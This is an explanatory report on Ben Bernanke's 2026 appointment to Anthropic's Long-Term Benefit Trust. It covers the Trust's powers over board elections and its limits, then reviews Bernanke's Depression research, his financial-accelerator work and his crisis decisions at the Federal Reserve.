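# Ben Bernanke's appointment to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

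## What did Anthropic announce, and what is the Trust that Bernanke joined?

The artificial intelligence company Anthropic announced on Thursday, 9 July 2026 that Ben Bernanke, the economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, had joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is a body of up to five people who own no part of Anthropic but elect a majority of its board of directors. Their task is to hold the company to its stated mission of developing advanced AI responsibly and in a way that benefits humanity over the long term.

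Bernanke ran the Fed, the US central bank, during the financial crisis of 2008. He had come to government from universities, where he had taught and studied economics for over twenty years, mostly at Princeton. He won a Nobel Prize in 2022 for his research on the Great Depression and the role of banks in financial crises. When appointed to the Trust, he was a Distinguished Fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

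The Trust's existing trustees formally appointed Bernanke, although Jaspreet Singh of Reuters, writing that day, and the business news site Quartz both reported that Anthropic had appointed him. In its announcement, Anthropic named the Trust as the body that made the appointment and explained that the existing trustees select each new one "in consultation with the company". It did not explain how much the company's opinion counts. The distinction matters because the trustees' independence would mean much less if Anthropic simply picked its own overseers.

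In his statement, Bernanke said that AI's potential is enormous, that the range of possible outcomes is just as large, and that the result will depend in part "on the institutions we build around it". He described Anthropic's governance as a way "to try to ensure" that the benefits far outweigh the risks. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, said that AI may have larger economic effects than any other technology in modern history, and that Bernanke's judgment would help the company better anticipate AI's effects on workforces and economies. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, praised the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" that Bernanke had shown at the Federal Reserve and called that the standard for trustees.

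Amodei was describing an adviser, someone who helps the company with a thing it already wants to do. Shah's word "independence" belongs to a different job, that of a supervisor. (None of the three gave an example of a decision on which a trustee might have to tell the company no, though one would hardly expect that in a press release.)

Like every trustee, Bernanke advises Anthropic's board and leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving the risks of AI and its effects on society, and has a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic also wants his help with its economic research and other areas of its work. Quartz reported that economic analysis would be his primary contribution, but Anthropic presented economics as the expertise he brings and did not rank his tasks. The trustees also occasionally write for the public. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's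 yearly account of how far it has lived up to its charter, closes with a commentary from the Trust.

### June or July?

Two *Fortune* articles give different months for when Bernanke joined the Trust. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026), published on 21 October, gives July. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published five days later, gives June.

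July is better supported than June. Anthropic wrote its announcement in the present tense and gave no earlier starting date, and Reuters reported the appointment as news the same day. Lichtenberg mentioned June in a series of one-line biographies, without giving a source for the date. The trustees may have voted in late June and the company waited a week or two to announce it, which would make both articles right, but that is a guess. It is safe to say only that the appointment became public on 9 July. The difference matters little, because on either date Bernanke joined within weeks of Anthropic sending confidential draft papers for a share sale to the US securities regulator in early June.

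### The company and its legal form

Seven co-founders started Anthropic in 2021. The San Francisco company develops large AI models and sells access to them under the name Claude. IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) cites the company's own filing, which lists revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first six months of 2026. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it sold shares to the public in November. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) gives the price as $83 a share.

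In an ordinary American company, the directors answer to the shareholders, who can elect, remove and sue them. The company also often pays directors in its own shares, so that they gain when shareholders do. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether such directors may put the public's interest ahead of profit. Anthropic avoided this dispute by registering in Delaware as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and against a specific public purpose. That purpose is stated in the company's founding legal document, the certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's is its mission concerning advanced AI and the long-term benefit of humanity.

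The effect of this law is easy to overrate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares, describes the balancing as a requirement. When Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023, it described the same law more modestly, as allowing directors to weigh the harm that releasing an AI system could do to outsiders alongside the money it would bring in. Both descriptions are fair, because directors of a public benefit corporation must consider the public's interest but can decide how much weight to give it. Only shareholders, not the public, can elect, remove or sue them.

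Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its legal form allowed directors to act in the public interest but did not make them accountable to the public or give them any incentive to do so. It created the Trust to try to provide that incentive.

### Why Anthropic added a Trust

Anthropic's reasoning starts from externalities, which are costs and benefits that fall on people who had no part in a transaction. A company's customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with it over prices and terms, but people who live next to a polluting factory usually cannot. Neither can the public when banks take risks that endanger the financial system, an example Anthropic gave in 2023. Anthropic thought that AI might create larger externalities than anything before it, including national security risks and large-scale economic disruption, and that laws and social norms had not caught up. It therefore wanted most of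 its directors to answer to somebody besides the investors.

This plan is nearly as old as the company. The documents for Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021, included a forerunner called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the design, fix those they found, and search for suitable members. It then amended its charter to create the present Trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the special class of shares, known as Class T, on which the arrangement is based. The trustees hold these shares, which have no economic value but entitle them to elect directors, at first a few and eventually a majority.

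The Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law. A normal trust has beneficiaries, such as a family's grandchildren, but the trustees of a purpose trust serve an aim. This Trust's aim is the same as Anthropic's own, and its trustees must use their powers to see that the company responsibly balances its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of those it affects.

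Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events and long-range questions. One example from 2023 was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them with security strong enough to withstand a hostile state, even if a competitor then reaches the market first. Anthropic did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly align. It called the structure an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend it to others.

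### Trustees and directors

As a trustee, Bernanke has no seat on Anthropic's board and no vote on its decisions. The board has seven seats, and its directors oversee the company and choose its chief executive, currently Dario Amodei, who hires and manages the staff. Anthropic expects the directors to make the important decisions about powerful AI.

Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings is one of the directors the Trust elected, according to a list that the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) compiled in October in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. If the board votes on whether to release a new model, Hastings has a vote. Bernanke can advise the board on the release, and he can vote with the other trustees on whether Hastings should remain a director. Any influence Bernanke has over the release is therefore through directors who know that the Trust elected them and can remove them.

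Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees in 2023, after a year-long search, and left the trustees to choose their successors. By July 2026 Shah was the only one of the original five still serving. Shah chose Bernanke together with two trustees whom the board had not picked itself: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Cuéllar left in August to take a senior post at Anthropic, and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. One of the five seats remained empty.

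### Pay, length of service and the unpublished rules

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic, take no share of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. The ban on equity matters in a company this large. At the May 2026 valuation, 0.01% of Anthropic was worth $96.5 million. Someone with a stake that size would lose money whenever a product was delayed, and trustees are supposed to be able to recommend a delay without a personal financial loss.

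Anthropic did not say how much Bernanke would be paid when it announced the appointment. The amount matters for his independence because people can come to depend on a generous fee that someone has to renew, just as they can on shares. This is probably a minor worry for someone with Bernanke's career, but it would be a larger one for a trustee with fewer other sources of income.

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that trustees serve one-year terms. The sentence was still on its website in October 2026, when loops quoted it as the current rule, and the company mentioned no different arrangement for Bernanke. If the rule applies to him, his first term ends in the summer of 2027, and he stays on only if the trustees re-elect him. Re-election is evidently possible, since Shah has been a trustee from the start. One year is short for this kind of work. A full term as a Federal Reserve governor lasts fourteen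 years so that governors can make unpopular decisions without fearing for their jobs. A trustee has much less security, although fellow trustees, rather than Anthropic's managers, decide on another term.

loops added a caution: the Trust Agreement, the contract that sets out how the Trust works, might contain further rules about selecting trustees, and in early October outsiders could not check, because Anthropic had never published it. The same was true in July. Bernanke lent his name to a body whose full rules the public could not read. As late as 22 October, Theo Francis of the *Wall Street Journal*, whose article appeared in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), was still describing an opaque trust with enormous influence over the company and undisclosed terms. Four days later Anthropic filed the agreement along with the S-1. It was among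 the 33 exhibits that Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, catalogued on the day.

Observers dispute whether the Trust can restrain Anthropic when it matters. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from before the disclosure, questioned whether the trustees could do anything that shareholders dislike. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees. It is equally unclear whether Bernanke's arrival affects this, or only gives the Trust a "rare institutional heavyweight", as The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) called him, without changing its powers.

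## What can the trustees do?

Bernanke's formal power as a trustee is a vote on how the Trust uses one share of Anthropic stock. The Trust held 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when the company merged them into one, as loops noted. This made no practical difference because the Trust owned the whole class both before and after. According to Anthropic's registration statement, the Trust can use this class of stock to elect and remove the "Class T directors", who fill a majority of the authorized board seats. The share carries no vote on matters put to shareholders in general, so the trustees influence the company mostly by choosing directors.

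### From a trustee's vote to a company decision

If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a model it had not tested properly, they could not order the company to wait. They would first have to agree on how to use the Class T share, and could then use it to replace directors they had elected. The new directors would vote on the release with the rest of the board, and a majority could instruct the chief executive to hold the model back. If the chief executive refused, the board could appoint another. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI, traces this chain and places last the executives and staff who build, train, release and price Claude.

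The trustees would usually not need to remove a director, because the threat of removal gives directors a reason to listen when the trustees raise a concern.

The trustees cannot tell a director how to vote. Every director has the same legal duties to the company, whoever elected them, and must use their own judgment. Hastings could listen to Bernanke's objections to a release, disagree, and vote for it in good faith.

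Directors can also fail to overrule a chief executive even when they clearly have the legal power to do so. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Those directors had enough votes but not enough support among the staff and investors on whom the company depended.

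### The duty that comes with a purpose trust

A purpose trust suited Anthropic because it wanted trustees to look after the interests of humanity, which is not a defined group of people who could sue them. The trustees must see that the company balances its mission against its shareholders' interests, which is a broader duty than keeping AI safe. A trustee who voted to replace directors over a risky release would be acting within that duty, and so, probably, would one who studied the release and decided that its benefits justified the risk. Bernanke therefore has a great deal of discretion, and it would be hard to prove that he had breached his duty.

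The Trust Agreement lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough, enforce the trustees' duty, according to a 2023 article by Anthropic's outside lawyers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The lawyers did not mention members of the public, although the Trust exists largely for the public's sake. This arrangement is awkward because the trustees supervise the company, and the shareholders may lose money if the trustees cause a delay. It could still benefit the public if a large shareholder came to believe that the trustees were ignoring a serious danger.

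### How the Trust gained its majority

Anthropic's board had five seats when the company created the Class T shares, at the close of an investment round in May 2023. The Trust was to elect one director at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised set amounts of money. It would elect a majority of the board within four years in any event. Anthropic said it chose this gradual approach because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought that a young company often works best with few people to consult.

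The board later grew to seven seats, so a majority now takes four.

| Date | Event | Sitting directors chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Anthropic creates the Class T shares | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins the board | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 2 |
| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 |

Kreps co-founded the data software company Confluent. Liddell is a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan, a physician, runs the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, Daniela Amodei said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and compared this with Anthropic's task of getting powerful technology to people safely.

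The evidence that the Trust chose Liddell is weaker than the evidence for the other three. Anthropic did not say in its February announcement who elected him, and loops assigned him to the Trust by elimination. Daniela Amodei may instead hold one of the Trust's seats and Liddell one of the others. The totals in the table would stay the same, but the Trust's majority would have included a co-founder who helps run the company, making it much less independent.

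The trustees' right to elect a director has little effect until they use it. Under Anthropic's original timetable the first election was due in 2023, but Kreps joined in May 2024. Zinner dates the Trust's right to four of the seven seats to February 2026, two months before Narasimhan became the fourth director. Finding a good director normally takes a few months, so these gaps do not show neglect, but they do show that the Trust can be entitled to more seats than it has filled. As late as October 2026 Kahn wrote that the Trust would "eventually" elect a majority, although it had already elected one and then lost it.

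Zinner, citing the final prospectus for the share sale, reported that one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. The trustees can therefore fill only three of the seven seats on their own authority, short of a majority. How much this matters depends on who gives the approval and on what grounds they can refuse it. In early October, loops had suspected such a limit because the certificate of incorporation referred to an unpublished "Voting Agreement" that could restrict whom the Trust appoints.

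### The empty seat

Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026, seven weeks before Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest. The trustees had not replaced him by 7 October, which left six directors. By loops's count, the Trust had elected Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. Holders of common shares had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares, the kind that investors buy in private companies, had elected Yasmin Razavi.

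The Trust's directors could have outvoted the other three if all four of its seats had been filled, but one was empty, so the board could split three against three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter, so Dario Amodei's side would win. To prevail, the Trust's directors needed the vote of an Amodei or Razavi. The Trust still had the right to a majority of the *authorized* seats, the phrase Anthropic uses in its registration statement, but its directors were no longer a majority of those voting.

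A vote to dismiss Dario Amodei might have gone differently. He would have had a conflict of interest, so he presumably could not have broken a tie. If he had not voted, the Trust's three directors would have outnumbered the other two. If he had still had his ordinary vote, the board could have split three to three, and he would have stayed in his job because the motion lacked a majority.

Even on a full board, the Trust can win by only four votes to three, so it would lose if one of its directors sided with the founders. The trustees could remove that director, but that would leave the board tied three to three and the decision with the chief executive. They would also need to fill the seat at once. Kreps's seat stayed empty for at least four and a half months, and Anthropic could release a model in far less time, so trustees who expected a confrontation would be wise to choose a candidate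 beforehand.

Under an older version of the charter, certain decisions, listed in a secret agreement, needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred shareholders (Razavi). The Trust's four directors would have made up only 57% of a full board of seven, so they would have needed either Razavi's approval or a fifth vote. loops found that this rule was no longer in the charter by October 2026, though he thought a separate agreement with investors probably still gave Razavi some special powers.

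The trustees could have filled the vacancy themselves by electing someone, and loops urged them to do so promptly. Filling it was probably the most important formal business waiting for Bernanke when he arrived.

It is less certain whether they have filled the seat since. A Reuters article of 27 October, which appeared as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, named Hastings as the lead independent director and Narasimhan and Liddell as the members of the board's safety and risk committee. It mentioned no successor to Kreps. The seat may have been empty, or the article may have left out a new director without a prominent role. The tie-breaking rule may also have changed, because Anthropic adopted a new charter when it sold shares in November. The October arithmetic applies to the new board only if the seat is still empty and the new charter kept the rule.

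### Notice, information and advice

The trustees' other powers help them find out what the company is doing and comment on it. Anthropic must notify the Trust in advance of certain actions that could greatly change the company or its business. loops gave the examples of the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

Anthropic calls these rights "protective provisions". In start-up investing, that term usually means a list of things a company cannot do without its investors' consent, but the Trust's version requires only notice. According to loops, the aim was presumably to let the Trust's directors block an action the trustees disliked, which seems right. The notice is then useful only if it leaves those directors time to act and there are enough of them to win the vote.

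Under an agreement with the company, the trustees can also request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an effort clearly out of proportion to its value. As an economist, Bernanke might well run into the first exception. If he asked which jobs Anthropic's customers were handing over to Claude, the company could have a legitimate reason to give him only totals, because the details would concern the customers' own businesses.

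The trustees can advise on almost anything. When Cuéllar joined them, Anthropic described the subject of their advice as how to increase the benefits of advanced AI and reduce its risks. The directors and executives can reject the advice, although they may hesitate to do so because the trustees elect most of the board.

The trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about new trustees and consider their views. According to Zinner, the trustees then give the board's Nominating and Governance Committee advance notice and decide by majority vote. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. A company listed on the Nasdaq exchange would normally need an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company", a status KSL attributes to the Trust's power over the board. That power therefore allows Amodei to sit on the committee,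 where she can object to new trustees before they are chosen but cannot veto them.

The trustees have had a more specific role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and deciding what safeguards they need. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy judged whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability. If they decided to release it, they first had to share the decision and the report behind it with the board and the Trust. The trustees could see the evidence and object before a release, but the company did not need their consent. The board had to approve any changes to the policy "in consultation with" the Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, so the 2024 rules show how it has involved the trustees but may not match what Bernanke receives now.

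The trustees also have an indirect connection to this work through the board's safety and risk committee. If loops is right about Liddell, the Trust elected both of the committee's members.

### No veto over a model

The trustees have power over the board, but they cannot block a release or any other company decision themselves. Bilanz introduced Francis's article by saying that the Trust can stop company decisions. In announcing Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic said that the Trust provided "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Both descriptions are reasonable only if they refer to the Trust's power over the board.

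As Popular AI pointed out, Anthropic's registration statement explicitly denies the Trust and its trustees any authority to manage the company day to day or set its strategy. The Class T share lets them vote on directors, but not on anything else that goes to shareholders generally. Their right to advance notice does not include a right to refuse. The Trust therefore has no direct veto over training or releasing a model. The trustees also do not approve individual product decisions, such as which requests Claude should decline.

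*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, *Fortune*, 2026) advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Trustees have no shares to lose in that situation, but they cannot order the pause. The executives and the board can, so the trustees' choice of directors matters a great deal.

The trustees also have no say in electing the other three directors. Since the share sale, the co-founders' Class F share has carried a majority of the vote for those seats. Zinner and Popular AI both stress that this vote is separate from the Trust's, so the founders' 50.1% does not let them fill the Trust's seats, and the Trust's four seats give it no part in general shareholder votes. (Whether others can take the Trust's powers away is a different question from what those powers are.)

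### One trustee among four or five

Bernanke cannot use even these powers alone. If the trustees use the Class T share by majority vote, as they do when they choose new trustees, he needs two colleagues to agree with him, whether there are four trustees or five. Filling the empty fifth seat would still help a trustee who wanted to act, because the two votes could come from any of four colleagues instead of three.

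Electing or removing a director takes three of the four trustees' votes, so a two-two tie leaves the board unchanged. Bernanke's vote decides the outcome only when two of the other three trustees want to act and the third does not. If all three want to act, they can do so without him.

A single trustee can still ask questions, argue with colleagues and advise directors and executives. The right to request company information may be less useful to a trustee acting alone, because Anthropic's lawyers described it as belonging to the trustees together and did not explain whether one could use it without the others. A trustee who is often outvoted also depends on those same colleagues for another term, although trustees can serve any number of terms. Bernanke could resign in protest without anyone's permission, but that would leave his side with one fewer vote.

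## What does Bernanke's record as a scholar and central banker offer?

Bernanke will have one vote among four or five, so he will have to get his way mostly by persuasion. He can draw on forty years of work on how financial crises spread, how to stop them and how to predict them, though his work on prediction has been much less successful.

### The 1983 paper

Bernanke won his Nobel prize mainly for one article, *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (1983), in which he tried to explain why the Great Depression was so deep and lasted so long. US industrial production fell by 46% between January 1930 and March 1933, and unemployment rose to 25%, according to the Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022).

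The leading explanation at the time came from the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who blamed a shrinking money supply. Frightened depositors had withdrawn cash, which drained the banks' reserves. Each dollar of reserves had supported several dollars of deposits, so the money supply fell by much more than people withdrew. The Federal Reserve could have created more money but chose not to. Bernanke accepted much of this explanation. Econs' *Ben Bernanke the right man at the right time* recounts that in 2002, by then a Fed governor, he apologized to them on the Fed's behalf, saying, "We're very sorry. But thanks to you, we won't do it again."

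But he thought the fall in the money supply left too much of the Depression unexplained. Economists usually expect the effects of a change in the money supply to wear off as wages and prices adjust, but the Depression lasted most of a decade. The fall also looked too small to account for the drop in output.

Bernanke added that bank failures disrupted lending. A small-town bank spends years learning which farmers and shopkeepers repay their debts. Savers elsewhere cannot easily take its place, because a shopkeeper's debts do not trade on any exchange. When the bank fails, that knowledge is lost, and another lender has to start again. Bernanke called the full cost of getting savers' money to good borrowers, including losses on bad borrowers, the "cost of credit intermediation". He argued that bank failures raised it sharply, and that borrowers' worsening finances raised it too. Prices and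 incomes fell while debts stayed fixed, so debt payments rose from 9% of national income in 1929 to almost 20% in 1932–33, and borrowers had less collateral to offer when lenders wanted more.

The timing of the fall in lending is some of the best evidence in the paper. Industrial production had dropped by a quarter by October 1930, but bank credit had hardly declined. Its long contraction began that November, with the first banking panic. In October 1931, the worst month for bank failures before the government closed all the banks in March 1933, loans shrank by an amount equal to 31% of that month's personal income. The surviving banks also became more cautious. They lent about 85 cents for every dollar of deposits in 1929 but 58 cents by early 1933, and put the rest into assets they could sell quickly if depositors panicked.

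Bernanke then ran a statistical test on monthly data from between the wars. In his simulations, unexpected changes in money or prices alone reproduced no more than half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. When he added the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing businesses, the average squared error of the simulations fell by about half.

Bernanke acknowledged that depositors might run on banks because they expect a slump, in which case bank failures would predict the slump without causing it. He replied that several of the panics followed events that had little to do with American factory output, such as a scandal at a large New York bank and the collapse of Austria's Kreditanstalt. He conceded that this might not convince a determined skeptic and concluded only that the evidence was "at least not inconsistent" with his theory.

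The Nobel organization's summary goes further, crediting Bernanke with finding that factors directly linked to failing banks accounted for "the lion's share" of the downturn. In his prize lecture, *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations*, Bernanke (2022) still described lost credit and lost money as complementary causes and left measuring their relative contributions to future research. Their effects are hard to separate because deposits and loans are on opposite sides of a bank's balance sheet and tend to shrink together.

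Later researchers found stronger evidence by comparing places and firms. One study that Bernanke cited found that where local banks were in distress, the industries most dependent on outside finance lost the most jobs. A national shortage of money alone can't easily explain that pattern. Another study estimated that fear of panics cut total bank lending by 15% between 1929 and 1933. The claim that bank failures made the Depression worse now looks secure, though the exact size of the effect is still uncertain.

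The theory also accounts for the slow recovery, since new lending relationships take years to build. Bernanke estimated that the financial system was impaired for about five years, from 1931 to 1935. In a survey covering 1933 to 1938, 30% of the smallest manufacturers that normally relied on banks reported that a bank had refused or restricted their credit, compared with 3% of the largest.

### The financial accelerator

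With the economists Mark Gertler and later Simon Gilchrist, Bernanke then studied whether a milder version of the same process operates in ordinary recessions. They argued that it does, through a "financial accelerator" in which a weaker economy damages borrowers' finances. This makes credit more expensive, which weakens the economy further.

Suppose a firm has assets worth 100 and debts of 80, and its assets lose 10% of their value.

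| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 90 |
| Debts | 80 | 80 |
| Net worth | 20 | 10 |
| Further fall in assets that would leave nothing for the owners | 20% | 11% |

The firm has lost a tenth of its assets but half of its net worth, because its debts did not shrink. Its lenders now have much less protection against losses, so they charge more or lend less. The firm cancels a planned purchase of a new machine. The machine's maker loses a sale, its own net worth falls, and its lenders grow cautious too. A small, brief shock can therefore have large and lasting effects. In a boom, the process works in reverse, as rising net worth makes it easier for firms to borrow and invest.

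Lenders also care about net worth because owners with little of their own money at stake have less reason to work hard. In the prize lecture, Bernanke illustrated this with a project that costs 1 and pays 16 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time if the entrepreneur makes an effort, and a quarter of the time otherwise. The effort costs the entrepreneur the equivalent of 3, and lenders need an average of 4 back for every 1 they lend.

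An entrepreneur who puts in 0.5 borrows the other 0.5, so the lenders need 2 back on average. The project pays only half the time, so they must collect 4 when it succeeds, leaving the entrepreneur 12. Effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which is worth 3 to the entrepreneur, just enough to justify the effort. An entrepreneur who puts in only 0.2 would owe 6.4 after a success and keep 9.6. Effort would then be worth only 2.4, which is too little to justify it. The lenders can work this out too, so they refuse the loan even though the project is just as good.

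The financial accelerator is hard to measure. Firms with more cash do invest more, as the theory predicts, but in *The Financial Accelerator and the Credit Channel*, Bernanke (2007) pointed out that cash may be a sign of good prospects, in which case those firms would invest more anyway. And if only the smallest firms pay much extra to borrow, the effect on the whole economy could be minor.

### "Likely to be contained"

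Bernanke gave that speech on 15 June 2007, sixteen months after he became chair of the Fed, when American house prices were already falling. He said that lenders without deposit insurance would charge a bank more if they doubted its health, but that even the smallest banks faced no absolute limit on how much they could raise. Two months later, investors began refusing to renew their loans to funds that held mortgages. At the height of the crisis, some of the weakest financial firms could not borrow even when they offered US government bonds as security.

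His best-known misjudgment came earlier that year. In *The economic outlook*, his testimony to Congress on 28 March, Bernanke (2007) said that the effect of the trouble in subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) "seems likely to be contained". He also warned that the housing slump could prove more severe than expected and spill over into jobs and consumer spending, but the Fed's main stated worry was inflation. That November, at a Joint Economic Committee hearing, Senator Charles Schumer told Bernanke that the subprime mess had proved to be "a contagion".

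Bernanke's explanation in *The Federal Reserve* (2014), a speech he gave shortly before leaving office, was that policymakers had relied on the wrong comparison. They had in mind the collapse of technology shares a few years before, which also wiped out a great deal of paper wealth but led to only a mild recession. The losses on subprime mortgages were moderate, but unlike the technology losses, they threatened heavily indebted firms funded by loans that lenders could withdraw overnight, and neither investors nor regulators could trace those firms' exposure.

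This answer is honest and rather damaging. Few people knew more than Bernanke about how financial trouble spreads, and the theory that explains the financial crisis was largely his own. But he could not find the weak points in 2007 from theory alone, because that required facts about particular firms and contracts that the Fed had not gathered or had not put together.

### Emergency loans, AIG and Lehman

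Once the panic started, Bernanke followed the nineteenth-century British journalist Walter Bagehot's rule that a central bank should lend freely to solvent institutions, against good collateral, at a penalty rate. But more than half of private lending took place outside ordinary banks, so the Fed used emergency powers to support the markets in which companies borrow for short periods and to lend to investment banks. As the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Turmoil* notes, the Fed had not lent directly to such firms since the Depression.

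Congress later ordered its auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the program. According to GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011), the emergency loans peaked at more than $1 trillion in late 2008. The table gives the highest amount outstanding for some of the main items, which peaked at different times.

| Assistance | Recipient | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar swap lines | Foreign central banks | $586 billion |
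| Term Auction Facility | Banks | $493 billion |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | Issuers of short-term company debt | $348 billion |
| Main credit line to AIG | The insurer AIG | $72 billion |
| Purchase of Bear Stearns assets | Buyer of the investment bank Bear Stearns | $29 billion |

The most disputed decisions came in one week of September 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on the 15th, and the next day the Fed rescued AIG with a loan secured on the company's insurance subsidiaries. Economists still argue over whether Lehman had enough sound collateral for a loan of its own. In an interview in the Brookings Institution's *Central Banking after the Great Recession* (2014), Bernanke denied that the government could have saved Lehman by asking Congress for money sooner. Even after the bankruptcy, with share prices falling sharply, the House of Representatives approved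 a rescue fund only on its second vote. Bernanke recalled a senator whose constituents' calls were all against it.

The economy lost fewer than 1.2 million jobs in the eight months before Lehman failed and nearly 5.4 million in the eight months after. Bernanke takes this as evidence that lenders' distress did more harm than homeowners' distress. The economists Atif Mian and Amir Sufi give more weight to homeowners' distress, and if they are right, the government should probably have spent more on helping homeowners. Bernanke replied that officials tried, but missing paperwork, overstretched lenders and limits set by Congress hindered them. The job figures are also awkward for Bernanke, because the more damage Lehman's collapse did, the more it matters whether the Fed could have prevented it.

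Other critics thought the rescues were unjust whatever their effect. Senator Bernie Sanders called them "socialism for the rich". Global Issues' *First Federal Reserve Audit Reveals Trillions in Secret Bailouts* (2011) quotes his statement and gives a total of $16 trillion. That total counts an overnight loan again each time the borrower renewed it, so it is much larger than the $1 trillion peak. The programs that had closed by July 2011 had made no losses. But repayment does not fully answer Sanders's objection, because a loan that nobody else will make is a valuable favor even if the borrower pays it back.

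Bernanke's main reply was that a collapse of the financial system would have hurt ordinary people most and made them even angrier. But he had also been too quick to promise that the rescues were exceptional. The Washington Times (2008) reported that in April 2008 he defended the Bear Stearns rescue as a one-time move, but the Fed lent to AIG less than six months later.

GAO also made less dramatic complaints that are more relevant to a trustee's work. The Fed had not tracked its total exposure across all the emergency programs or estimated what it could lose in a bad scenario. It had not fully documented why it extended credit to affiliates of a few investment firms. Eight of the ten largest contracts with outside firms were awarded without competition, mostly because of urgency. The conflict-of-interest rules did not specifically bar New York Fed staff from investing in some of the companies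 it was helping.

Congress then took away the Fed's power to rescue individual firms and required the Treasury secretary's consent for broader emergency lending. Bernanke supported both changes because the same law gave the government a proper way to wind down a failing financial company.

### Bond purchases, a target and press conferences

By the end of 2008 the Fed had cut its main interest rate from 5.25% to almost zero and could go no lower. It began buying long-term bonds instead, including $1.25 trillion of mortgage bonds by March 2010. Such purchases leave fewer bonds for investors, which raises bond prices and lowers yields, making mortgages and business loans cheaper. The Fed's assets grew from less than $1 trillion before the crisis to about $4 trillion when Bernanke left in January 2014.

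Some economists had warned that the bond purchases would cause high inflation, but they did not, and inflation was still below the Fed's goal when Bernanke stepped down. Other skeptics pointed out that the economy was growing at only a little over 2% a year. Bernanke answered that without the purchases it might have grown more slowly or even shrunk, which nobody can check directly. He joked that bond buying "works in practice, but it doesn't work in theory". He had firmer support in the many studies that found the purchases lowered long-term interest rates and raised the prices of other assets. Those studies will not satisfy anyone who objected to the unfairness, because higher asset prices first help people who own assets.

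He had arrived at the Fed wanting it to explain itself better. He thought an unelected body with such powerful tools owed the public an account of how it was using them. He introduced quarterly press conferences. In January 2012 the Fed announced its first explicit long-run inflation goal, 2%, and in December 2012 it said it expected to keep its interest rate near zero at least until unemployment fell to 6.5%, as long as inflation forecasts stayed under control. Bernanke also appeared on television, took questions from students and visited a military base to talk to soldiers and their families.

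### Reviewing the Bank of England

Bernanke had long admired the Bank of England's approach to inflation. In July 2023 the Bank's governing body asked him to find out what was wrong with its forecasts. According to City AM's *Bank of England commits to 'once in a generation' reform*, the forecasts had badly underestimated the inflation that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the Bank had then raised interest rates further and faster than it had signaled.

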